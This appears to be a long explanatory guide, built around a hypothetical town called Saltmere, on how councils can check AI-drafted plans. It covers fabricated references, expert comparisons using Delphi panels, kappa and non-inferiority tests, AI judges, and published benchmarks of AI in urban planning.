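The calculation works only if she chooses the claims at random, for instance by numbering them and letting a computer pick. If she picks the ones that look suspicious, she will probably find more errors but can't calculate the overall error rate. She should also check all the most important claims, which are the height of the embankment, its cost, the number of homes at risk and the legal requirements, and then use random sampling for the rest.

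### Why reviewers miss false references

The cases suggest that people trust fluent drafts too readily. South Africa's Cabinet approved both the AI policy and the white paper on immigration, and the communications department's own checks raised no concerns about the policy's references until News24 reported on them. Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably protect people from it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes journalists, researchers and government consultants caught out by errors in AI text, some of whom knew that AI makes mistakes. *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI shapes public discourse, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, as its author acknowledged.

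These cases are all failures, and they don't show how often reviewers succeed, because an organisation that finds a fake reference before publication has no reason to announce it. The reviewers may also simply not have opened the references, rather than having trusted the text. That habit did little harm when authors rarely invented whole journals. It would explain the white paper especially well. According to iAfrica, the department's initial review suggests that somebody added the suspect references afterwards and that the text doesn't cite them, so a reviewer who read only the text would have had no reason to look them up.

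The right remedy depends on the explanation. A warning that AI wrote the draft might make overly trusting reviewers more careful, but it will achieve little if checking references is nobody's job. Malatsi accepted that his department had both "a systems challenge" and "a people challenge", and criticised institutions for relying on staff to disclose AI use when they could build systems that check what staff submit.

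Governments have mostly responded with new rules. South Africa's communications department plans to require disclosure and validation, and its Home Affairs department wants AI checks and declarations in its approval process. Home Affairs has also asked a law firm to review every policy document it has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newfoundland and Labrador now tells bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI and reserves the right to assess the risks with its own tools.

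There is little evidence yet on how well such measures work. Heydari and Alavi found human oversight among the most frequently recommended remedies for hallucinations, but 16 of the 21 sources in their review are reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. A rule that "a human must review the text" also does not help if the reviewer trusts the text too much.

The people who found the errors came from outside the organisations, examined particular references and often knew the subject. Rudge works on welfare law, and the Tromsø researchers study schools. Someone who knows a professor's work may notice at once that he never wrote a cited book, even if its title looks plausible to a general reviewer.

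Saltmere could copy this by giving the references to a flood specialist who had no part in the drafting. For each reference, she would open the source and paste into the drafting record the sentence that supports the claim. This is harder to do without thinking than ticking a box marked "reviewed", because she has to find the sentence. She could still ask a chatbot for it, so somebody else should check a few of the sentences against the sources.

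The council can also measure how well its reviewers find errors. Suppose a colleague hides ten false claims in the review copy, and the specialist finds eight of them along with four real errors. She seems to catch about 80% of errors, so the plan probably contained five real ones and still has one left. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it will undercount the remaining errors if the planted ones are easier to spot than real ones. A list of the planted errors would help the council remove them all before publishing the plan.

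### Errors that leave nothing to check

All five checks start from something in the text, so they can't find what the author left out. For example, in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, Ndzendze (2026) complains that South Africa's draft policy did not cover how AI affects international exchange in higher education. Whether or not that topic belongs in an AI policy, replacing the draft's six fictitious references with real ones would not have added it. The Policy Innovation Lab advises officials to ask what an AI system's output may leave out, as well as what it contains.

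Checking a plan against a list of required contents can catch some omissions. If the law requires a flood plan to consider alternatives, a checker can use the list to see whether the Saltmere plan has a section on them, but not to tell whether the consultant considered them seriously or had a model write half a page dismissing them.

Correct facts also don't show that the plan has the right priorities. Suppose the council spends its first year's budget on the riverside path and leaves the pumps for the nursing home until the fourth year. Residents could think this is a bad schedule even if every cost and date in it is accurate.

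The proposal itself may not suit the place. If Saltmere stands on gravel, floodwater can seep under the embankment, however high it is, and come up in the cellars behind it. If the plan never mentions the ground, checking its claims won't reveal this problem. An engineer who knows the town would ask about the gravel straight away, but she would be judging the plan's quality, which takes more than a list of claims.

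The judge in the HHS case made a similar distinction. K-12 Dive reports that he wrote that the administration was "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" on how to prevent teen pregnancy, but could not impose them on grant recipients without a reasonable explanation. Checking the seven articles showed that the explanation was weak, but couldn't show whether the department should have preferred a different policy.

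## Designing a comparison with expert assessment

To find out whether an AI tool's planning work is good, and not merely free of false facts, a council can compare it with what qualified people do on the same task. Much depends on how the council sets up the comparison. If an engineer reads the AI's flood chapter and calls it reasonable, the council learns little, because she might have said the same about a quite different chapter. A more informative test has seven steps:

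1. Fix the task and the material.
2. Choose the experts.
3. Write a scoring guide.
4. Have the experts do the task before they see the AI's answer.
5. Hide from the raters who wrote what.
6. Measure how far the experts agree with one another.
7. Compare the AI with the experts.

The council should write all this down before it starts, or it will be tempted to choose whichever measure makes the tool look best. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws together recommendations on testing AI, also favours registering the protocol in advance.

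### The task, the experts and the scoring guide

"Is the AI good at flood planning?" is too vague to test. Saltmere could ask the AI to read a plan and say which of 100 required items it contains, or give it a survey, a budget and a set of laws and ask it to propose ways of protecting the lower streets. The task also needs a date, because laws change. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on American legal research, specifies the date to answer for whenever the law might change.

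People and software should get the same material. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using ChatGPT to evaluate the integration status of wetland conservation*, had ChatGPT score Nebraska county plans that people had already scored. The people could see the maps, but ChatGPT received only the text, so it could not find a wetland that appeared only on a map. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to disclose such differences, along with the number of human participants. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 tests of AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human result for comparison, and only one of those stated how much time the people had.

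The council also needs to set aside some material for testing and not use it to refine the prompt. Lin and colleagues refined their instructions to the AI on five plans and tested them on 20 others. If Saltmere's consultant adjusted her prompt until the AI scored last year's plan correctly, that result would be little evidence that the AI could score the next plan correctly.

The choice of experts also affects the result. In *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots*, a Belgian project on pollution and health, environmental scientists, policy experts and social scientists each assessed only the aspects in their own field. For Saltmere, a hydraulic engineer could judge the embankment, a lawyer the flood regulations and a care manager the evacuation of the nursing home. No one who helped draft the plan should assess it. The answer sheet also needs a box for "outside my expertise".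 Experts in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, complained that for questions outside their expertise they could only choose "very low confidence", which means something different.

A scoring guide defines "good" through specific questions that two people can answer separately. Drozdov and colleagues had lawyers write yes-or-no criteria, about nine per question, each necessary for a correct answer and together sufficient. Assessors using Saltmere's guide might check whether a proposal considers at least one alternative to a higher embankment, addresses water seeping through the gravel, and explains how the nursing home's residents would get out.

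If a proposal meets nine of ten such criteria but omits the gravel, the cellars will still flood. An average score can hide such a failure. The best model in the legal test earned 85.4% of the available points but met every requirement on only 42.9% of the questions. The council should therefore mark some criteria as essential and report how many proposals meet all the essential ones.

The guide can also be too narrow. If it requires an underground wall to stop the seepage, a proposal that solves the problem with drains and pumps will lose marks. "Deals with seepage" is a better criterion because it leaves the method open. Before the real test, two experts should try the guide on a few old plans and rewrite any criterion they understand differently.

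### Independent work and hidden authorship

An expert who has read the AI's three options may find it hard to think of a fourth, so she should write down her own answer before reading them. The council should store her answer where nobody can change it. Lin and colleagues had two people score the plans and a third check the scores, then finalized the scores before the test began.

If the comparison includes the experts' own proposals, the raters should not know which proposals came from the AI. An "AI-generated" label swayed readers in the headline experiments, and it could sway experts too, in either direction. The council can give all proposals the same layout, identify them by code number, and present them in random order.

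In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people judged each pair of research reports without knowing which method had produced which. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected three blind reviews of each of 45 answers for *BenGER*, a test of AI on German law exams. The person who had set the exam question also reviewed the answer, but the researchers excluded that review when they measured agreement because that person already knew the intended solution.

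Raters may still recognise the AI's proposals by their style. After they finish scoring, the council can ask them to guess who wrote each proposal. If half came from the AI and the raters guess right much more than half the time, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI.

### Setting the standard with the Delphi method

Experts can't look up the answers to some questions, such as how many homes a once-in-200-years flood would damage in Saltmere. The Delphi method is one way to get a usable estimate from a panel. *Z-drug abuse and dependence*, a Brazilian medical guideline that used the method, lists four principles: the experts are anonymous, they answer in several rounds, they receive a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the organisers combine the answers statistically. The rounds end when the panel meets a criterion the organisers set beforehand.

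With five engineers, for example, the organisers could decide to stop when the middle three estimates are all within 10% of the median.

| Round | Estimates of damaged homes | Median | Middle three within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300, 380, 400, 450, 900 | 400 | No |
| 2 | 420, 520, 600, 650, 850 | 600 | No |
| 3 | 550, 600, 620, 650, 800 | 620 | Yes |

After the first round, everyone reads the anonymous reasons for each estimate. The engineer who wrote 900 points out that cellars will flood through the gravel. The others hadn't thought of this, and most raise their estimates considerably. In an open meeting, a junior engineer with the same argument might have kept quiet after a professor said 400.

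The AI's estimate is then compared with the panel's median of 620 homes and its range of 550 to 800. The range matters as much as the median, because an AI that estimates 700 still falls within the range of the experts' own answers. An AI that estimates 400 has probably failed to account for the gravel, as most of the engineers did at first.

Agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers have read one another's answers and some may have given in. The council has to use the first round to find out how far experts agree independently. Panels also shrink between rounds. The Delphi panel behind *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline on reporting consensus methods, had 72 members, of whom 58 completed the first round and 51 the third. *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond,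 Nummi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 34 Finnish planners, but only 13 joined the online discussion that followed and 10 completed the final survey. If the engineer who wrote 900 dropped out after round 1, the panel would reach agreement sooner, even though nobody had answered her argument.

Panels can also rate the AI's answers directly. Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments*, suggest having many researchers, who together cover the full range of scientific views, rank chatbots' answers on climate change in repeated rounds. This method works better for explanations than for single numbers, but it can't show what the experts would have written on their own, because they see the AI's answers from the start.

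### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

For a checklist, the obvious measure is how often the AI and the expert agree. For example, both might read a plan and decide whether it meets each of 100 indicators, such as "names an evacuation route".

| | Expert: present | Expert: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: present | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| AI: absent | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

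They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 indicators, or 75%. But an AI that answered "present" every time, without reading a word, would agree with this expert on 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.75, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each gave the same number of "present" and "absent" answers, but at random. The probability that both would say "present" is then 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, and the probability that both would say "absent" is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which means the AI achieved a bit more than a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. The AI that always says "present" gets a kappa of 0.

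Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the AI makes, so the council should also look at the table. The expert judged 30 items absent from the plan, and the AI marked 15 of them as present. If the council used this AI to look for gaps in its plan, the council would miss half of them. The opposite mistake is rarer, since the AI marked only 10 of the 70 items that the expert judged present as absent.

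With 100 indicators, kappa is also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.16 to 0.59. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared AI judgements with a lawyer's on 30 documents and warns that a sample this small gives only a rough indication.

Labels such as "fair", often used for a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, are not very informative without a human comparison. If two experts who score the same plan separately reach a kappa of 0.40, an AI in that range agrees with the expert nearly as well as a colleague would, but if they reach 0.80, the AI is far behind. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a real example with AI judges on two sets of texts. The best judge had a kappa of 0.753 on one set, where people reached 0.920, and 0.620 on the other, where people reached 0.562, so it did better relative to people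 on the set where its kappa was lower.

### Weighted kappa for graded scores

Many scoring guides have more than two levels. Lin and colleagues gave 0 if a plan didn't meet an indicator, 1 if it partly did and 2 if it fully did. Ordinary kappa treats a 1 in place of a 2 as no better than a 0 in place of a 2. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

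The next table splits the "present" answers from the earlier example into partly and fully met.

| | Expert: 0 | Expert: 1 | Expert: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 0 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| AI: 1 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| AI: 2 | 3 | 7 | 20 |

The AI and the expert give the same score for 60 indicators, differ by one point for 35 and by two points for 5, so most of the AI's mistakes are small. With one penalty point for each point of difference, the observed disagreement is 35 + 2 × 5 = 45. The disagreement expected by chance, calculated from the row and column totals as before, is 82. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 45/82, or 0.45, compared with 0.39 for ordinary kappa.

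Some researchers square the differences, so a two-point difference counts as four penalty points. For the same table, this gives 0.52. The council should choose the weights before it sees the scores, or it could improve the AI's result just by changing the formula.

Lin and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle several raters and missing scores. For one county's plan, which was unusually weak, the AI matched 69.64% of the human scores, yet alpha was −0.16, slightly worse than chance. When a plan lacks most of what the guide asks for, two raters will often both give a 0, so frequent agreement is weak evidence that they judge plans the same way.

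### Deciding how much worse is acceptable

A test that finds "no significant difference" between the AI and the experts doesn't show that they are equally good. With only ten indicators, almost no difference will be statistically significant. The council should instead decide in advance how much worse than the experts the AI can be and still be good enough for its purposes, and then require evidence that the true gap is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

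*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares a panel of experts, for example three, with a second panel in which the AI's score replaces one expert's score for each item. By default, the second panel may show at most 10% more disagreement than the first. If the experts' agreement (alpha) is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the second panel's disagreement may rise to 0.44 and its alpha may fall to 0.56. Software repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the items. The AI passes only if the second panel stays within the limit in at least 95% of them, so a result that is good on average but unstable fails. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if the experts' alpha is below 0.2, because the experts then share hardly any judgement for the AI to match.

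*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes an earlier version that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the AI or that person is closer to the others. The AI passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of them. It gets an allowance for being cheaper, which is largest when the people are experts, because their time costs most. With the expert allowance of 0.2, a large enough test could count the AI as beating an expert even if the AI matched or beat the expert on 70% of the items and the expert matched or beat the AI on 89%.

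That trade-off may be sensible for sorting thousands of survey answers, but it makes less sense for an embankment, where the expert's fee is tiny compared with the damage from a mistake. Calderon and colleagues suggest that evaluators in high-stakes fields can require more than half the wins. Saltmere could also set a smaller allowance and add a separate rule for essential items, such as requiring the AI to find every missing legal requirement that all three experts found.

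### When a second AI may judge

Experts can't score thousands of answers, so researchers often have a second AI apply the scoring guide. This works best when the guide leaves little room for judgement. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge for planning questions with a set answer and a panel of five experts for questions that required professional judgement.

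An AI judge needs to be tested separately against people. Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers and three AI models apply the guide to 341 items. The lawyers' average kappa was 0.644, while the models reached 0.708 to 0.726 against the lawyers' majority verdict. The researchers chose a model that wrongly passed 5.6% of the items and wrongly failed 7.0%. A model with a slightly higher kappa wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%, so it would have understated every system's performance.

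*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of AI in finance, describes a way to calibrate an AI judge without a human scoring every answer. Two AI judges scored 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then scored those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. The second group is necessary because both judges can make the same mistake. The researchers gave this group more weight in the final calculation because it represented all 2,748 answers on which the judges agreed. The better judge matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts.

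Switching to the other judge raised the scores by 4 to 15 points, although it didn't change the study's conclusions. A council that tests one tool in March and another in September should therefore use the same version of the same judge for both, or have the new judge rescore the old answers.

A judge of AI tools will mostly read AI-written text, so the calibration sample has to include it. Nagl and colleagues found that their main AI judge could stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people, but it failed the same test on answers written by AI. Their sample was small, so this result is tentative. The judge's prompt also needs to be tested on scenarios that weren't used to choose it. Deng and colleagues compared nine versions of the prompt on 60 scenarios, and the chosen version ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts, with a correlation of 0.67. Some of that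 agreement is luck, because the version was picked as the best of nine, so it will probably be a little lower on new scenarios.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 kinds of rating task. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. A council can't assume that an AI judge that worked for law will also work for planning.

### What experts can't settle

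Experts often disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average. If Saltmere compared the AI with a single engineer, it might be measuring her habits more than the AI's quality. With several experts, the council can report where the AI falls within their range and treat the questions they disagree on as open.

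Experts can also agree and be wrong. When Lin and colleagues checked where ChatGPT's scores differed from the human scores, they found relevant passages that all three people had missed. They were right to leave the human scores unchanged for the test, because correcting only those that differed from ChatGPT's would have favoured the AI. However, some of the AI's "errors" therefore weren't errors. A council that wants to correct its standard should have a new expert rescore all the disputed items and a sample of the undisputed ones, without telling her who gave which score. Hard evidence, where available, should override everyone's opinion, as with the 1987 flood survey.

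Residents know things that planners don't, such as which lane floods first or whose cellar fills while the street is still dry. Raymond and colleagues note that planners can collect local knowledge through interviews, surveys, focus groups and public hearings. In a test, residents could answer the same questions about their streets as the experts, again before seeing the AI's answers. Their scores need to be compared with the AI's separately because, as Omar and colleagues point out, an AI can pass against the whole pool of raters while disagreeing with a small group in it. If Saltmere added four residents of the lowest street to a panel of 20, the AI could get that street wrong and still pass.

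Other questions have no correct answer. Experts can estimate what it would cost to move the lowest street and how much safer its residents would be, but whether the extra safety is worth breaking up a neighbourhood depends on what people value. Such questions also come up in expert panels without warning. In the flame retardant study, one or a few experts raised the ethical case for restricting the chemicals before there was enough proof of harm. A toxicologist's training doesn't give her view on that question more weight than anyone else's.

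Deng and colleagues count it as a failure if a model responds to a conflict between preserving a neighbourhood and building affordable housing by listing every consideration and then recommending a balance of all interests. They argue that a professional has to take a position. A consultant owes her client a recommendation, but in Saltmere the elected council makes the choice. The guide could fairly award points for setting out the options, who gains and loses from each, and which values would favour each, but not for choosing the same side as the panel.

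### Hidden in the test, labelled at publication

Hiding the AI's role from raters is consistent with printing it on the plan's cover for residents. Raters judge the text, and knowing who wrote it could distort their scores, whereas knowing the plan's origin can help residents decide how far to rely on it and what to check.

The raters should know that some of the proposals come from AI, but not which ones. The organiser keeps the list of code numbers in the drafting record and reveals it once the scores are final. A proposal that only the raters see isn't published, so Article 50's labelling duty for public-interest text doesn't apply to it. Saltmere shouldn't put an unlabelled AI plan out for public consultation to see whether anyone objects, because residents would be taking part in a real decision and haven't agreed to be test subjects. When the council publishes the final plan, it can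 print the test result next to the label.

### How much testing is enough

Drozdov and colleagues needed about four hours of lawyers' time to write and review each question. At that rate, a hundred questions would take about 400 hours, which is too much for a town of 9,000 but feasible for a ministry or for thirty towns that use the same tool. The table shows one way Saltmere could match the effort to the stakes.

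| What the AI does | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a leaflet about the riverside path | One reviewer | Reads it with a short scoring guide |
| Summarises 230 comments | Two reviewers | Each lists the main points of the same 50 comments before seeing the AI's summary |
| Checks many plans for missing items | Three experts | Score about 100 items separately, then compare the AI using kappa and a margin set in advance |
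| Proposes how to protect the town | A full panel, with residents | Delphi estimates, blind comparison of proposals and a published account of the disagreements |

The row should depend on the number of people affected and whether the council can undo a mistake, not on the document's length. One sentence setting the height of the embankment deserves more scrutiny than twenty pages of local history.

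Even if a tool passes the test, individual plans still need review. A tool that finds 95% of missing items can still fail to notice that Saltmere's plan lacks an evacuation route. The result also applies only to the version the experts tested. If the provider updates the model, the council can rerun the stored items and compare the new answers with the experts' original scores, which takes far less time than assembling another panel.

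## What comparisons with planners and policy experts have found

Before Saltmere assembles its own panel, it can look at comparisons that researchers and governments have already run. They cover exam knowledge, professional judgement, scoring existing plans, drafting policies and sorting consultation responses. A model that answers planning law questions well may still be bad at identifying what a plan lacks, so the council should look for results on the task it would use a model for. Most of these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

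### Exam questions

Planners in China have to pass a national examination to register. Candidates need 60% in every subject, and only about one in ten passes each year. *UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 300 multiple-choice questions based on the 2022 examination. The questions were divided equally among planning principles, related fields such as transport and ecology, and management and regulations.

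The models averaged 38% on principles, 44% on related fields and 35% on regulations, while random guessing would give about 21%. Only Qwen2-70B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed all three subjects, with 62%, 71% and 64%. The Llama, Gemma and GPT models, trained mainly on English text, averaged only 27% on the Chinese regulations, compared with 46% for the Chinese models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most models fall short of a certified planner and that regulations are a particular weakness.

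In each subject, 20 of the 100 questions had between two and four correct options out of five, and a model had to pick exactly the right set. Even Qwen2-70B did so at most 45% of the time. These questions are probably the closest to office work, because a builder who needs three permits has to be told about all three.

An examination's answer key gives a clear standard, but it limits the test to questions with an agreed answer. No human planners answered these 300 questions, so the models' scores have to be compared with the pass mark instead. Zheng and colleagues equate the pass mark with the top 10% of human proficiency, which is too generous to the models that passed a subject. The 10% figure is the share of candidates who pass the whole examination, and every registered planner has passed it. Qwen2-70B was only two questions above the pass mark in planning principles and might fail on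 a different set of questions.

The published results also seem to contain a copying error. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same scores in every subject as an older Llama model about a ninth of its size.

### Questions of professional judgement

In June 2026, Deng and colleagues published a test with 405 scenarios, in a Chinese and an American version. They drew on the same Chinese examination, preparation material for the American planners' examination, and university courses. Of the 25 models they tested, 22 were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from October 2025, scored best overall, averaging about 84%.

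Such scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o mini answered 37% of the single-answer questions correctly in UrbanPlanBench, but 95% of those in the Chinese version of the newer test. For UrbanPlanBench, Zheng and colleagues recorded the option the model rated most probable. For the newer test, Deng and colleagues let the models reason first. They had also used a language model to help rewrite the questions, which may have made them easier. Neither percentage reliably measures how much GPT-4o mini knows about Chinese planning.

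Deng and colleagues sorted their questions into five levels of thinking, each with its own format. The scores are averages over all the models and both countries.

| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Choose the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Use planning knowledge to solve a problem | 76.2% |
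| Analyse | Decide whether a claim is true or false | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models are better at analysis than at understanding how concepts relate to each other. The question formats offer a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Guessing gets about half of the true-or-false questions right, and correcting for this as kappa does reduces 81.8% to about 64%. Picking a whole set of correct statements by luck is much harder. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern persists after adjusting for how difficult experts found the questions, but this doesn't remove the advantage of guessing.

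The "evaluate" level is also oddly named. In one example, the model has to supply the term "multiple nuclei model" for a city with several centres, which tests vocabulary. A low score at this level is poor evidence that a model can't weigh up a planning proposal.

The five experts on the panel considered the models' answers adequate for a preliminary analysis when a question combined transport, environmental and social concerns. They were less impressed by answers about who would oppose a project, how to sequence it, or how to negotiate. The models also mixed up planning concepts. GPT-4o mini, for example, accepted the claim that medieval European towns developed through functional zoning, which is a modern idea.

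Deng and colleagues conclude that planners can delegate literature reviews, scenarios and first analyses to AI, with normal professional review, but should interpret regulations, resolve conflicts of values and decide implementation strategy themselves. The experts' comments support some of this, but the scores give it little support because the averages for the four fields of planning differ by less than four percentage points, from 65.6% for planning practice to 69.3% for cross-disciplinary questions. The conclusions would fit much better with an earlier figure for planning practice, 48.2%, which a chart in the paper corrects.

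The paper's title refers to a comparison with professional judgement, but the paper gives no scores for human planners on the same scenarios. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether Claude Haiku does better or worse than experienced planners. It would be ahead if they scored 80% and clearly behind if they scored 95%.

Deng and colleagues also warn that models' knowledge of planning systems varies by country. The eight American models scored 13.6 points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one, but three of them account for most of that gap. The other five averaged a difference of about 3 points. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 41% on the easiest Chinese questions, while most of the much smaller models scored over 90%. A technical fault seems at least as likely to explain that low score as a lack of knowledge about China. Neither test covers European planning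 law, so Saltmere would have to write its own questions about the rules it has to follow.

### Scoring existing plans

The wetland study by Lin and colleagues is closer to a planner's daily work. GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 20 local plans from Nebraska on 56 indicators, such as whether a plan protects a buffer zone around wetlands. They scored each indicator from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). The paper appeared in November 2026, but the models did the scoring in February and March 2025.

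The study tested each model with a basic prompt and with an optimised one that included detailed scoring criteria. Software refined the optimised prompt over about 1,000 rounds, which cost about $150. In the table, the alpha values and the present-or-absent figures for the basic prompt are averages of the published results for individual plans and indicators.

| Agreement with the human scores | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, optimised | GPT-4o mini, basic | GPT-4o mini, optimised |
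|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score (0, 1 or 2) | 47.7% | 62.2% | 43.4% | 58.8% |
| Same answer on present or absent | 72% | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| Average Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The first row suggests that optimising the prompt helped a lot, and Lin and colleagues emphasise this gain. But the other rows show that GPT-4o became no better at deciding whether a plan covered a topic at all, and that its agreement beyond chance barely rose. One possible reason for the small rise is that the new prompt led it to give the most common score more often, which also raises agreement by chance.

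The two researchers who originally scored the plans did far better than the models, reaching an alpha above 0.80. On average, neither model came near the 80% agreement that plan-evaluation researchers commonly expect.

Lin and colleagues reviewed errors between scores of 0 and 1 and found that nearly 60% came from misinterpreting an indicator or applying it too broadly. For example, Butler County's plan says to limit development in sensitive areas such as floodplains. GPT-4o gave the plan a point for low-density building standards, although the plan contains no such standards. In Saltmere, a model might similarly count "the council will consider vulnerable residents" as an evacuation plan for the nursing home. The models also tended to score a passing mention as a detailed policy, giving it a 2 where people gave it a 1.

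Other errors arose because the software split each plan into excerpts and gave the model at most 20 of them for each indicator, which sometimes left out the decisive paragraph. Many current models can process a 200-page plan at once, which should prevent this kind of error but not the misreading of planning terms.

Agreement was high for specific items, such as a definition of wetlands (95% for GPT-4o with the optimised prompt), and low for broader ones, such as adapting road standards to conservation (30%). However, some of the results for single indicators must be wrong. For cooperation with environmental organisations, the paper reports 95% agreement on the three-point scale but 35% on present or absent. These figures can't both be correct, because the present-or-absent measure merges two of the three scores, which can't lower agreement.

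Lin and colleagues classify 17 of the 56 indicators as reliable enough for AI scoring with human verification, and nearly half as unusable. They conclude that the models can help human scorers by finding relevant passages and providing a second opinion, but can't replace them. Each setup ran only once on the 20 plans, all from one state, so the list of reliable indicators may not hold elsewhere.

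According to Lin and colleagues, Fu and colleagues ran the first test of this kind with the older GPT-3.5. The model often misread planning terms, and simple prompts didn't fix this. The plans in Fu's study came from larger counties with more professional staff. Across the two studies, agreement tended to be higher for counties with more planning capacity and lower for poorly organised plans. That is unfortunate for small towns like Saltmere, which have the most to gain from a cheap second review of their plans.

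### Drafting policies

Testing how well a model writes policy is harder, because two good policies may have nothing in common. In *Generative pre-trained transformers for climate scenarios*, Calleo and Di Zio (2025) combined a language model with a spatial version of the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements about places on a map. The model used the panel's results to draft policies for adapting Dublin to the climate of 2050, for the experts to refine. *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi*, a related study of Cork, Galway and Limerick, also used AI to turn experts' judgements into pictures of the future.

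Calleo and Di Zio propose a statistical coefficient that combines a spatial score with an importance score. Such a coefficient can help a council sort a long list of drafts. If Saltmere's experts had placed most of their marks on the lowest street and stressed flooded cellars, a proposal for pumps there should rank above one for a new car park on the hill.

But a high rank would mean only that the proposal matched the experts' concerns. The pumps could still be too weak or too expensive. The coefficient also depends on the panel, so if no expert thought about the gravel under the embankment, a proposal to stop the seepage might rank low. Calleo and Di Zio present Dublin as a demonstration of how AI can reduce experts' workload. The abstract gives no agreement figure and no comparison with policies written by experts, so it doesn't show that the drafts were as good as a planner's.

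*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports a field study in the English district of Kirklees that comes closer to a real test, although it examined residents working with AI, not AI on its own. The researchers recruited 29 people, who met in two groups in April 2026 to develop local climate proposals. One group could put questions to an assistant that searched a collection of scientific and council documents and was built on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. Facilitators typed in the questions and read out the answers.

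Two climate officers from the council and a university researcher then scored all 42 proposals from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had written them. All three scored the proposals from the group with AI higher, by 1.6 to 1.7 points on average. Spaiser and colleagues express this as a 37% improvement. That percentage depends partly on how strict the assessors were. The researcher gave lower scores than the officers, so almost the same difference in points was a larger percentage increase.

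The assistant seems to have prevented weak proposals more than it produced outstanding ones. Both groups wrote some proposals that scored 7, 8 or 9, but only the group without AI regularly wrote any that scored 1, 2 or 3. A council that wants to fund only the three best ideas might therefore gain little from using the assistant. The group with AI also wrote fewer proposals, 18 compared with 24, because waiting for answers slowed the discussion.

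The biggest limitation is that the experiment had only one group with AI and one without. The statistical tests treat the 42 proposals as separate cases, but people at the same table influenced one another, and one group may have contained better writers. All three men and two of the three members of a local park group worked without AI. Repeating the experiment with ten groups of each kind would give a much firmer answer.

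The assistant made mistakes too. In a single answer, it called the residents' area a suburb and then a rural area. Some participants with access to AI rated their own knowledge lower afterwards, and the facilitators worried that people might trust their own experience less. In Saltmere, a resident who knows which lane floods first might keep quiet because the chatbot didn't mention it.

### Sorting consultation responses

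The UK government has built an AI tool called Consult for one planning-related task, analysing responses to public consultations. It proposes themes for each question and assigns every response to the themes that fit. Its first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records that 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded between December 2024 and February 2025.

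Scottish officials checked and refined the themes, then reviewed the AI's sorting by hand. They agreed with it in most cases, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an F1 score of 0.76 and describes the resulting theme rankings as nearly identical to the expert reviewers'.

The F1 score combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the AI's theme assignments that the reviewers accepted, and recall (R) is the share of all correct assignments that the AI had found:

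F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

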